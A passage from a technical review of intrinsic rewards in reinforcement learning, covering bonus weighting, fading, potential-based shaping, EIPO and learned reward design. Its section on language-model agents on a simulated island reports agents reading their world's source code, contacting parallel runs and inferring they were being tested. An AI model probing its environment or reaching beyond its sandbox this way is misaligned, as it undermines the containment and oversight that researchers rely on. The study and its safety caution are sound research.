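| DIAYN | Five states | At most half the time |
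| Absolute change in beliefs | Alarm and four bits | Yes for the alarm, no for the four bits |
| Information gain | Alarm and four bits | Yes, except for the tie described above |
| Squared change in beliefs | Alarm and four bits | Yes, with the same exception |

Viteri and colleagues also prove that a more informative policy gets a higher undiscounted total of either of the last two rewards, if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability at the start. They construct a score with this property for any set of worlds, but there is no general way to compute it.

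The researchers built small environments to expose these failures, so the failures don't show how often a count bonus misleads an agent in practice. The permanent choice of mode also matters. In Jin and colleagues' setting, the environment resets each episode, so an agent could play in one episode and inspect in the next.

The standard also measures only what an agent knows, but a later task may depend on what the agent can still do. If the user's task turns out to be displaying a particular digit, the agent that inspected knows which button to press, but its display is off. A physical robot that can't undo its choices benefits from keeping its options open, and this standard leaves out that benefit.

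### Language models on an island

Unlike the agents so far, which had to learn nearly everything from their own experience, a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge and can act without a reward formula. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents without a task for 30 hours, each on its own copy of a simulated island. Each agent was the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. It read text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a ring and a rock. Every hour the island reset and the agent's session restarted, so the agent could carry over only the files it had written.

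The agents climbed, stacked cubes into towers, laid out pictures on the ground and invented versions of basketball and bowling. One spelled its name in cubes. Another drew a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, choosing a new subject each time, but it never got onto a raised platform.

The program computed no reward during these runs, and the model's weights did not change. The study therefore tests how a trained language model behaves without a goal, and provides no evidence about any intrinsic reward formula. The agents' behaviour was partly prompted. All 13 agents received a file stating that they were naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring, and whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to keep doing whatever it wanted. Five additional agents ran without the curiosity file and with a shorter prompt, but the tests described below did not include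 them. The hourly restarts also affected behaviour, because agents left in a single session for several hours became less active and often fell into idle loops.

Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four goals, with an hour for each. They compared these agents with 13 others that were identical except that their memory files were blank. The Spire is the highest point on the island.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | With blank memory files |
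|---|---|---|
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 agents built more than two | 2 of 13 did |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

Since the two groups used the same model, the difference had to come from what the experienced agents had written down. The researchers confirmed this by deleting specific knowledge from the agents' files. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers removed every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three goals didn't change.

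Six agents discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it in mid-jump. The researchers hadn't known that the simulator allowed this, because an AI coding assistant had added the rule when it wrote the code. Deleting the technique from one agent's notes made it take 19 minutes to get a block onto the Spire, instead of 60 seconds. But the deletion also led the agent to put more objects there in the other test, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

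Some of the agents' notes were wrong. One agent had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built poor towers until the researchers deleted this note, then built significantly taller ones. Two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than the worst tower from any agent with blank files. An agent whose notes say a method doesn't work has little reason to try it again, so an early mistake can last for the rest of its life.

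The comparison shows that experience without a task can help with later tasks. It doesn't show that free play is the best use of 30 hours, because no group spent that time practising set exercises or acting at random. The researchers had also designed the island with most of the useful techniques in mind, so there were useful techniques for the agents to discover.

*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from written knowledge in *Minecraft*. Groups of three language-model agents chose their own goals in separate worlds and pooled what they learned. A program merged their notes every two game days and tried to resolve contradictions, which might catch some false beliefs. The notes also helped a new group, which used a different language model, survive and explore. However, the control agents had no lasting memory, so the main comparison can't separate the benefit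 of sharing notes from the benefit of keeping them.

An agent that chooses its own activities is also harder to control. Laskin and colleagues warned in 2021 that robots trained without a task reward might harm themselves or their surroundings. Cloos and colleagues saw some unwanted exploration in early runs, before they isolated the agents. Some agents read the source code of their world, and others found parallel runs and began interacting with them. Some inferred from the names and arrangement of nearby folders that they were in an experiment, and started writing notes about what it was testing.

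Cloos and colleagues caution that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and could weaken the oversight that keeps agents under control. They recommend developing play alongside existing safety methods, with extra monitoring and containment, and only in places built for safe exploration rather than, for example, in a car on a public road.

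## Combining both rewards in one learner

An agent that learns from both rewards usually maximises the weighted sum introduced earlier:

$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}$$

The intrinsic reward here is an exploration bonus. Whether it draws the agent away from the task depends on the mixing weight $\beta$ and the discount factor.

Suppose an agent can take one of two corridors. The first leads to a goal that gives a reward of 1 on the fifth step and ends the episode. The second leads straight to a flickering screen that gives an intrinsic reward of 0.1 at every step forever. The discounted return is $\gamma^4$ for the first corridor and $0.1\beta/(1-\gamma)$ for the second.

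| Discount factor | Return from the goal | Return from the screen | The screen wins once $\beta$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.656 | $\beta$ | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | $10\beta$ | 0.096 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | $100\beta$ | 0.010 |

A higher discount factor usually helps an agent with a distant goal. Here it increases the value of watching the screen far more than the value of reaching the goal, because the agent is rewarded only once for the goal but indefinitely for watching the screen.

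A bonus is most likely to keep an agent from finishing a task when finishing cuts off the bonus, as it does here because the goal ends the episode. If the agent could collect the reward of 1 and then watch the screen, it would skip the goal only if $\beta$ exceeded 1.6 at $\gamma = 0.9$, or 2.0 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### Scaling the bonus and fading it out

How far to lower $\beta$ depends on the units of the task reward. If reaching the goal gave 1,000 points instead of 1, every threshold in the table would be 1,000 times higher. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) warn that environments with very different reward scales may need different weights. Designers therefore put the rewards on a common scale before choosing $\beta$. Burda and colleagues rescaled the bonus, as described earlier. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues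 (2022) also rescaled the task reward, which worked slightly better across 61 Atari games.

Someone still has to choose $\beta$, and small differences matter. On three hard-to-explore Atari games, the Never Give Up agent did better on average with a maximum weight of 0.3 than with 0.2 or 0.5. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) tried nine weights from 0.01 to 100 in a simulated hallway, and none of their agents learned much at either extreme. Chen and colleagues found that a bonus about as large as the task reward helped a lot in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*.

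Schäfer and colleagues also object that a long search for the best weight is itself a form of exploration. The search may settle on whichever value happens to lead the agent to the goal, and the published score then overstates how much the bonus itself helped.

A designer can start with a large $\beta$ and lower it during training instead of keeping it fixed. In the corridor example, the goal becomes the best choice again as soon as $\beta$ drops below the threshold. Chen and colleagues found that a steady decrease beat the original constant bonus. But if the bonus fades before the agent has found the goal, the agent goes back to acting at random, and if it fades too slowly, the agent wastes training on the screen. Badia and colleagues point out that a novelty bonus that fades by itself has the same timing problem. A familiar room stops earning a bonus even if it is the only way into rooms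 that the agent has never seen.

A fading bonus also makes the reward non-stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state pays less than it used to. This misleads the agent's value estimates. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, and that the agent has correctly learned that the screen is worth 1. The bonus then drops from 0.1 to 0.05, which makes the screen worth 0.5. A common learning rule moves the old estimate a tenth of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of what comes next:

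$$0.05 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.95$$

The estimate falls only from 1 to 0.995, because the target is computed from the same outdated estimate. Getting halfway to the correct value takes 69 updates, or about 690 with $\gamma = 0.99$. In the meantime, the agent keeps returning to a place that is no longer worth visiting, and the bonus there keeps falling.

### Separate value estimates and discounts

The return from a sum of rewards is the sum of the separate returns, so an agent can estimate the two values separately and add them:

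$$V = V_{\text{ext}} + \beta V_{\text{int}}$$

Burda and colleagues used one network with two outputs, one estimating future task reward and the other estimating future bonuses. Because the estimates are separate, the target for the task estimate doesn't shift as the bonus fades, and each reward can have its own discount factor.

Burda and colleagues settled on a discount factor of 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus. In the corridor example, using 0.999 for both makes the agent prefer the screen once $\beta$ exceeds 0.010, but lowering only the bonus's discount factor to 0.99 raises that threshold to 0.10. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, raising the task's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the average score, and raising the bonus's as well made it worse. The size of the gain is uncertain because the averages came from five runs, and ten new runs of the best setting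 gave very different scores.

The two returns can also end at different times. Burda and colleagues let only the intrinsic return continue past "game over". If the extrinsic return continued too, an agent could collect a reward near the start of the game, die deliberately and repeat this forever.

A learner with two estimates did slightly worse than a learner with one when both rewards had the same discount factor and stopped at "game over", so having two estimates is not useful in itself.

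Language-model developers can also discount the two rewards separately. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts the reward for a correct answer, so that it shrinks the longer the model takes to reach the answer, but doesn't discount the reward for correct formatting. The paper classifies the formatting reward as intrinsic, but it seems closer to reward shaping because its purpose is to put answers in the form that the checking program requires.

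Even with two estimates, the agent has only one policy, which maximises the sum of both rewards. Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often began to behave dangerously, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that dangerous situations are hard to get into, so the agent has seen few of them and still receives a bonus for them.

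### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

Schäfer and colleagues use the bonus to influence which data the agent collects, but not to train the policy that does the task. An exploring policy trains on the task reward plus the bonus. A second policy trains on the task reward alone, using the exploring policy's steps. A fading bonus can't disrupt the second policy's value estimates, because the stored steps don't include it.

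The cost is that the task policy has to learn from behaviour that isn't its own. One standard correction multiplies the influence of each step by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{task}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{explore}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the task policy would choose an action half the time and the exploring policy chooses it once in a hundred times, each step with that action gets a weight of 50. A few such steps can dominate an update. No correction can make up for missing data on actions the exploring policy never tries.

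Schäfer and colleagues tested the method in two kinds of environment. In *DeepSea*, the goal lies at the far corner of a grid, so an agent that explores thoroughly will reach it. In *Hallway*, the goal may lie partway along, and the agent has to stay there to collect more reward. On some of the harder tasks, the separate task policy reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best single-policy agents. It also worked with a wider range of bonus weights.

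But no version was reliable in every environment. The one that did best in *DeepSea* had a negative average return in nearly every *Hallway* task. Penalising differences between the two policies made training steadier.

Results on Atari were much worse. Chen and colleagues adapted the method to random network distillation and tested it on the games where that bonus is most useful. Its score relative to agents trained without a bonus averaged 1.5, compared with 385 for the ordinary bonus. The interval around 385 runs from 86 to 757, so a few games probably account for most of the gap, but the adapted method clearly failed to find the rewards that the bonus is meant to help agents reach.

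### A range of policies

The Never Give Up agent learns 32 policies at once, with intrinsic reward weights from $\beta = 0$ to $\beta = 0.3$. The policies share one network, which receives the current $\beta$ as an input. The policy with $\beta = 0$ has a discount factor of 0.997, and the most exploratory one has a discount factor of 0.99.

Badia and colleagues designed the bonus so that it wouldn't fade away. The agent compares each observation with a memory of the current episode and earns a larger bonus if it finds nothing similar. The memory is cleared when the episode ends, so the agent can earn the bonus for visiting a familiar room again in the next episode. A second factor, based on random network distillation, multiplies the bonus by up to 5 for observations that are new across all episodes so far. Because a bonus that never fades would permanently distort a single policy, the set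 of policies includes one that gives the bonus a weight of zero, and the user runs that policy after training.

In *Pong*, a single policy with $\beta = 0.3$ averaged −9.4 points, so it usually lost. With 32 policies, the zero-weight policy averaged 19.6, above the human average of 14.6. In *Breakout*, however, the zero-weight policy scored 533, while a similar agent trained without a bonus scored 838. Badia and colleagues suspected that the policies interfered with one another through the shared network.

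Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) addressed this in their next agent, *Agent57*, by using two networks, one for each reward. They tested the change in a room of 225 squares, empty except for one coin. Picking up the coin pays 1 and ends the episode. The best task policy walks straight to the coin, whereas the best exploring policy avoids it and visits every other square, for the same reason that the agent in the corridor prefers the screen. With a single network, the zero-weight policy performed worse and worse as the largest weight in the set increased. With two networks, it performed far better. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, explains that the split stops training on one reward from disturbing the network weights that predict the other.

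Agent57 also chooses among its 32 policies, each of which pairs a weight with a discount factor. Before every episode, a simple rule usually picks a promising pair based on the task returns each has earned recently, but sometimes it picks one at random. In *Gravitar* and several other games, Agent57 began with exploratory policies and moved to policies with a smaller bonus and a longer horizon. In *Hero*, it generally used policies with a large bonus throughout.

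Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the Atari set. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for *Skiing*, where the only reward comes at the end of the run.

Agent57's results are weaker evidence for intrinsic rewards than they seem. Badia and colleagues gave the same selection rule to an agent that had no bonus and could vary only its discount factor. That agent beat the benchmark on 54 games, and its median score was higher than Agent57's. *Skiing* seems to depend mainly on a long horizon, because an agent with no bonus and a fixed discount factor of 0.9999 also beat the benchmark there. The combination is most useful when a designer doesn't know in advance whether the environment requires exploration or a long horizon, and can run billions of steps to find out.

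### Tying the bonus to task performance

Chen and colleagues start from a rule that the bonus must not cost the agent any task reward. If $J$ stands for expected return, their method, EIPO, aims for

$$\max_\pi J_{\text{ext}+\text{int}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{ext}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{ext}}(\pi')$$

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as the target. The mixed policy trains on

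$$(1 + \alpha)\, r_{\text{ext}} + r_{\text{int}}$$

The algorithm raises $\alpha$ when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the other policy, and lowers $\alpha$ when the mixed policy earns more.

In the corridor example with $\beta = 1$, the screen is the better choice at both of the first two discount factors. The goal becomes the better choice again once $\alpha$ passes 0.52 at $\gamma = 0.9$, or 9.4 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Until one of the policies has found the goal, both earn a task return of zero, so they satisfy the rule trivially and the agent is free to explore.

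A fixed weight has almost the opposite effect. Caron and colleagues point out that maximising a weighted sum of the two rewards amounts to maximising the task return while collecting a minimum intrinsic return. The agent therefore has to keep exploring even when it has nothing left to find, unless the bonus fades.

Chen and colleagues estimated the probability that one method would outscore another across 61 Atari games. An agent with the ordinary bonus had a 49% chance of beating an agent with no bonus, which fits the earlier finding that bonuses help in some games and hurt in others. EIPO had a 65% chance of beating the agent with no bonus and a 59% chance of beating an agent whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. In most games $\alpha$ rose during training, which matches a fading bonus, but in *Carnival* it fell late in training and the score then jumped.

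EIPO needs two policies that take turns collecting data and stay similar enough to learn from each other's experience. It also adds two settings, the starting value of $\alpha$ and how fast $\alpha$ changes. The same settings gave less consistent gains when the curiosity module replaced random network distillation.

### Turning the bonus into a potential

EIPO can only estimate whether the agent is obeying its rule, so it can't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Potential-based shaping does guarantee this, but the original theorem assumes that the potential depends only on the current state, so it doesn't cover most bonuses, which depend on everything the agent has seen since training began.

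Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, prove that the guarantee extends to such bonuses if the potential meets a condition at the end of each episode. They also give recipes for converting an existing bonus. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe the approach as changing the potential on an episode's last step so that it cancels all the earlier bonuses. For example, if an agent earns a bonus of 0.1 on each of three steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, a charge on the fourth step has to be

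$$\frac{0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081}{0.9^3} \approx 0.37$$

Watching the screen until the episode ends is then worth nothing overall. The bonus can still steer the agent early in training, presumably because the agent receives the bonus long before it learns to expect the deduction.

Forbes and colleagues tested their conversions in two small grid worlds. The conversions stopped the agent from settling on a bad policy and sometimes sped up learning, with negligible extra computation. The guarantee doesn't cover most forms of empowerment, because it holds only when the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's future actions.

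Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling the bonus at the end of each episode. If the bonus stands for knowledge, the agent still has that knowledge when the next episode begins. They propose potentials that carry over, can only rise, and have an upper limit. With $h_t$ as the agent's whole history up to step $t$, the bonus is

$$F = \gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

Eventually during training, the potential can barely rise any further. After that, it can make a bad policy look better than a good one by at most a tiny amount.

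The simplest test has 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 whenever the agent pulls it. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. Once it has tried all 100, the bonus is $0.9 \times 100 - 100 = -10$ at every step, whichever lever it pulls, so the bonus no longer affects the choice. With this potential, agents tried more levers and still learned to pull the right one every time. Agents with a bonus for varied pulls kept switching between the right lever and others, because that gave a higher total of reward and bonus.

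The Mountain Car experiment is a harder test. The car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up speed, and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the flag. Lidayan and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding distance from the bottom:

| Bonus | Result over ten runs |
|---|---|
| Current distance, added directly | The car climbed higher early on, but learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus |
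| Current distance, used as a potential | The bonus did no harm, but didn't help |
| Greatest distance so far, used as a potential | The car learned to reach the flag sooner, without exploiting the bonus |

The second bonus probably failed because it penalises the car for rolling back, which it has to do to gain speed.

### Where a bonus helps

The methods so far apply the same weight everywhere at a given moment, but exploration may be worthwhile in only some rooms. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to output a weight $\beta(s)$ for each state. The network learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the discounted task reward that follows. If surprises near a locked door tend to come before success and surprises near the screen don't, the weight should rise at the door and fall at the screen.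 A penalty keeps the weights from drifting to extremes.

In a set of small grid worlds with sparse rewards, agents with this method learned faster and more steadily than agents with a fixed weight. But the method has two weaknesses. Until the agent receives a task reward, every return is zero and there is nothing to correlate with, so the network can't help find the first reward. Also, states close to the goal come before high returns whether or not exploring there is useful, so the network may encourage exploration where the agent needs it least.

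Lidayan and colleagues offer a more exact account of when exploration is worthwhile. They treat what the agent has learned as part of its situation, alongside its physical state. Let $V(s,h)$ be the best return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it has seen history $h$, and let $h_0$ be its history at the very start, when it knows only what is typical of such environments. Then

$$V(s,h) = \underbrace{V(s,h) - V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

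The first part is the return the agent gains from what it has learned. The second is the return it could expect from its current position if it had learned nothing. A good bonus directs the agent toward whichever part the learning algorithm underestimates. Searching an empty wing of a maze has value as information because the agent won't need to search it again, while watching random pictures has none because nothing the agent sees there can raise its later return.

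In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where each meal is worth 21. A nearby bush has better food in 10% of cases and none otherwise, and crawling between the two costs 5. Suppose a meal at a good bush is worth 100. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying on the weed is worth 210 and checking the bush is worth about 219. With $\gamma = 0.5$, staying is worth 42 and checking is worth 9. A large enough bonus for visiting new places would send the caterpillar to the bush in both cases, but it would benefit only when $\gamma = 0.9$. Whether a bonus helps therefore depends on the agent's horizon and how often such bushes are good, as well as on the bonus formula.

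This account also explains why a bonus for seeking surprises and a bonus for avoiding them can both work. Avoiding surprises suits an environment where unpredictable things are usually dangerous, but in a safe environment, rewarding it leads the agent to keep looking at something predictable, such as a wall.

A novelty bonus handles one part of *Montezuma's Revenge* badly. The first level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To get through the last two doors, the agent has to save keys by walking past two easier doors that would reward it immediately. Burda and colleagues found that their bonus gave the agent too little reason to do this, so it saved keys only rarely and by accident.

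### Payment and interest

In people, one reward can reduce the appeal of another. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported an experiment with preschool children who liked drawing. They promised some children a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, with no certificate on offer, those children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had never expected one. Psychologists call this the undermining effect. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments and found that rewards such as money or prizes tended to reduce interest if people expected them, while praise tended to increase it. Other psychologists dispute how general the effect is.

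This doesn't happen with a fixed weighted sum of the two rewards. If drawing earns an intrinsic reward of 0.1 and sorting parcels earns an extrinsic reward of 1, the agent will sort parcels. But the formula for the intrinsic reward doesn't include the extrinsic reward, so drawing still earns 0.1 when the extrinsic reward stops.

An agent's behaviour can resemble the undermining effect for a different reason. Suppose an extrinsic reward leads an agent to draw 100 times when it would otherwise have drawn 25 times. A count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ then falls to 0.1 instead of 0.2, so the agent will draw less once the extrinsic reward ends. The extra practice causes this drop, and the same amount of practice without the extrinsic reward would have the same effect. To reproduce the undermining effect, a designer would have to make the intrinsic reward, or its weight, depend on the extrinsic reward.

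### Symptoms and changes to try

Besides coverage and the unscaled bonus, a designer should log the task return separately from the total, because the total rises when the agent gets better either at the task or at collecting the bonus.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The total return rises while the task return falls | The bonus outweighs the task | Lower $\beta$, or use a constraint such as EIPO's |
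| The agent reaches the goal's surroundings but avoids finishing | Finishing cuts off the bonus | Let the intrinsic return continue into the next episode, or convert the bonus to a potential |
| The bonus is near zero, coverage has stopped growing and the task return is still zero | The bonus faded too early | Slow the fading, or use novelty that resets each episode |
| The bonus stays high in the same few places | The formula rewards noise | Change the formula, since a new weight won't fix it |
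| The agent keeps returning to places where the bonus has already dropped | The value estimates are out of date | Slow the fading, or estimate the two values separately with a lower discount factor for the bonus |
| A small change in $\beta$ decides whether the agent learns at all | The rewards differ in scale, or one estimate is distorting the other | Rescale both rewards, then try separate networks |
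| The exploring policy finds the goal but the task policy doesn't learn to reach it | The two policies have drifted too far apart | Penalise the difference between them |
| The agent does the task well, then starts taking pointless risks | Only rare, dangerous situations still earn a bonus | Fade $\beta$ to zero, or run a policy trained with $\beta = 0$ |

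## Learning the intrinsic reward from the task reward

The methods in the previous section adjust the weight of a hand-written intrinsic reward. A program can also search for the intrinsic reward itself by training agents on many candidate rewards and keeping the one whose agent does best at the task.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, gave this search a precise form. An evaluation measure $F$ scores an agent's whole life, for example by counting its meals. The agent learns from a separate reward function $r$, and the problem is to find the $r$ that leads to the highest average score:

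$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards and $P$ is the range of environments the agent may face. $A(r)$ is a particular learning agent using reward $r$, and $h$ is everything that happens to it during its lifetime in environment $E$. To evaluate a candidate, the program puts a new agent in a random environment, lets it learn for one lifetime, and records its score. It repeats this many times and averages the scores.

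The inspiration is evolution, which in effect scores animals by their descendants but has given them brains that reward food, sex and play. An agent's score covers its whole lifetime, including its early mistakes, so a reward that would produce a perfect policy after a million steps is no use to an agent that lives for 10,000.

If the candidates include a reward that copies the measure, the best candidate can't, by definition, do worse than that copy. The experiments show how much better it can do and which behavior it rewards.

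### Paying for things the measure ignores

In the first experiment, two boxes stand in two corners of a 36-square grid. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to open the box and eat on the next step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards, each a list of values for different combinations of hunger and box positions, and scored each by the number of meals the agent ate in 10,000 steps.

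| Situation | Best reward found | Best reward based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes now open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Just opened a box, other box open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Just opened a box, other box closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry in any other situation | −0.01 to −0.05 | −0.005 |

The best reward includes a bonus for opening a box, although the measure doesn't count this. It is also more than twice as large for a meal when the other box is open too. This leads the agent to run back and forth between the boxes. The strategy works well because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the agent can usually walk to the other box in less time. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box.

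In a second version the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best reward again favoured opening boxes. The agent therefore spent its early life learning where the boxes were and how to open them, and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with some other rewards kept the boxes open even more of the time, but often opened a box without stopping to eat.

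The other experiment used a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in a different corridor. The agent couldn't see the worm until it reached it. The candidate rewards combined a payment for eating with a payment for taking an action that the agent had not taken recently in the same place:

$$r = \beta_F \,[\text{just ate}] + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

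where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action there. Repeating an action after one step earns nothing from the second term, and repeating it after ten steps earns 90% of the maximum.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best found ($\beta_F = 0.147$, $\beta_c = 0.989$) | 408.7 |

The search gave the second term nearly seven times the weight of eating, even though the measure counts only worms eaten. The score of 1.1 makes the gain look larger than it is, because the agent with that score always took the action its model rated best and never explored at random. It learned to expect worms where it had found them before, and got stuck. The comparison with random movement is more informative. The agent with the best reward ate nearly seven times as many worms as one that moved at random.

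### Correcting for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that internal rewards help because they make up for something the agent can't do. They tested this by giving agents specific limits and searching for the best reward for each agent.

In one test, the agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With a short planning horizon, it often found no reward within reach and had no basis for choosing a direction. An added reward for actions it hadn't taken recently made it search the corridors systematically, which in some cases helped as much as planning two steps further ahead. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from any position, no reward did better than the plain reward for eating. The added reward also didn't help at a planning depth of zero, because that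 agent moved at random regardless of reward.

Other agents could plan as far ahead as they liked but had a faulty picture of the world:

| Limit | What the best reward adds to eating | Worms per 1,000 steps, eating only | With the best reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't see distant worms or remember where it has looked | A payment for actions not taken recently | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
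| The agent can't tell two dark squares apart | A penalty where its model is often wrong, and a small bonus for novelty | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| The agent's model ignores how a fan pushes it | The same | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The comparison agent in the first row remembers where it has looked. In the other two rows, it avoids the squares that cause trouble. The reward almost closes the gap in those two rows because a reward can easily encourage an agent to avoid a place, but it can't make up for the missing memory in the first row as fully.

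Potential-based shaping would not have solved these problems. An agent with a faulty model already follows the best policy according to that model, and shaping leaves that policy unchanged. To improve the agent's behavior, the reward has to change what the agent tries to do, so a reward that compensates for one agent's faults may hurt an agent that doesn't have them.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits needs no correction to its reward. This is nearly true by definition, since an agent that already gets the highest possible score has nothing to gain from a different reward. But such an agent would also need unlimited time to learn, which no practical agent has. Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, make a similar argument about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would have the most descendants by caring only about descendants,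 but it helps everyone else to value eating and sex as well.

### Learning a reward by gradient ascent

Trying every candidate is practical when a reward consists of a few numbers, but not when it is a neural network. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis instead improved the reward gradually during the agent's life. Their method works for agents that plan with a fixed model. They also proved that a flexible enough reward can compensate for an arbitrarily bad model, by showing how to choose rewards so that planning gives each action any desired score. The reward can therefore encode a complete policy.

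Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to agents that learn their policy. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy and $\eta$ the parameters of the intrinsic reward. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records the states, actions and task rewards.
2. An inner update improves the policy on the sum of both rewards:

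$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_{\text{ext}+\beta\,\text{int}}(\theta)$$

3. The program estimates how a small change in the new policy would affect the task return alone, $\nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{ext}}(\theta')$.
4. It calculates how the new policy would have differed if the intrinsic reward had been slightly different, $\nabla_\eta \theta'$.
5. An outer update multiplies the two and adjusts the intrinsic reward:

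$$\eta' = \eta + \alpha'\, \nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{ext}}(\theta')\, \nabla_\eta \theta'$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are step sizes. Strictly, step 3 requires new experience gathered with the new policy. To save time, the method reuses the recorded experience and corrects for the difference between the policies.

For example, suppose a robot can pick up a key or leave it. The key later opens a door worth a task reward of 1, and without the key the robot earns nothing. The robot picks up the key with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, with $\theta = 0$ at first, so it does so half the time. The intrinsic reward for picking up the key is $\eta$, which also starts at 0. With $\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, the inner update is on average

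$$\theta' = 0.4 \times 0.25 \times (1 + \eta) = 0.1\,(1 + \eta)$$

Raising $\eta$ by 1 would therefore raise $\theta'$ by 0.1. At $\theta' = 0.1$, the task return rises by about 0.25 per unit of $\theta'$. Multiplying these two rates gives 0.025, so with an outer step size of 4, $\eta$ rises to about 0.1. The robot now receives a reward as soon as it picks up the key, before it reaches the door. If keys had led to traps, the product would have been negative and the robot would have received a penalty for picking one up.

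Like the learned weights in the previous section, the method can't help the robot find the first task reward, because step 3 gives zero until the robot has opened the door. Devidze addresses this by combining a reward that the agent learns for itself with an exploration bonus.

Zheng, Oh and Singh's results are now mainly of historical interest. Agents with a learned reward outscored agents trained on the game score alone on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than ten percent on nine. However, the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward on each game and reported the best, while the other agents used default settings. Their tests on five simulated robots are more convincing because they didn't tune the settings for each robot. The task reward arrived only once every 20 steps, and the learned reward helped four of the robots and hurt one.

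They also trained the robots' policies on the learned reward alone. Three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. A constant reward for staying alive could not have produced these results because it doesn't reward moving forward, so the learned reward must reflect much of what the task requires.

This method does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups it with later methods that train a reward to improve task return but also lack a theorem guaranteeing this. A limited agent benefits partly because the learned reward can change the best policy, but this also means that the designer has to check the result by experiment.

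The measure also doesn't have to be a sum of rewards. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) allows measures such as the Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's profit with its risk. The method alternates between learning rewards that predict the overall measure and training a policy on those rewards. In a driving simulator, it outperformed the winner of a 2020 competition.

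### Knowledge that outlasts the agent

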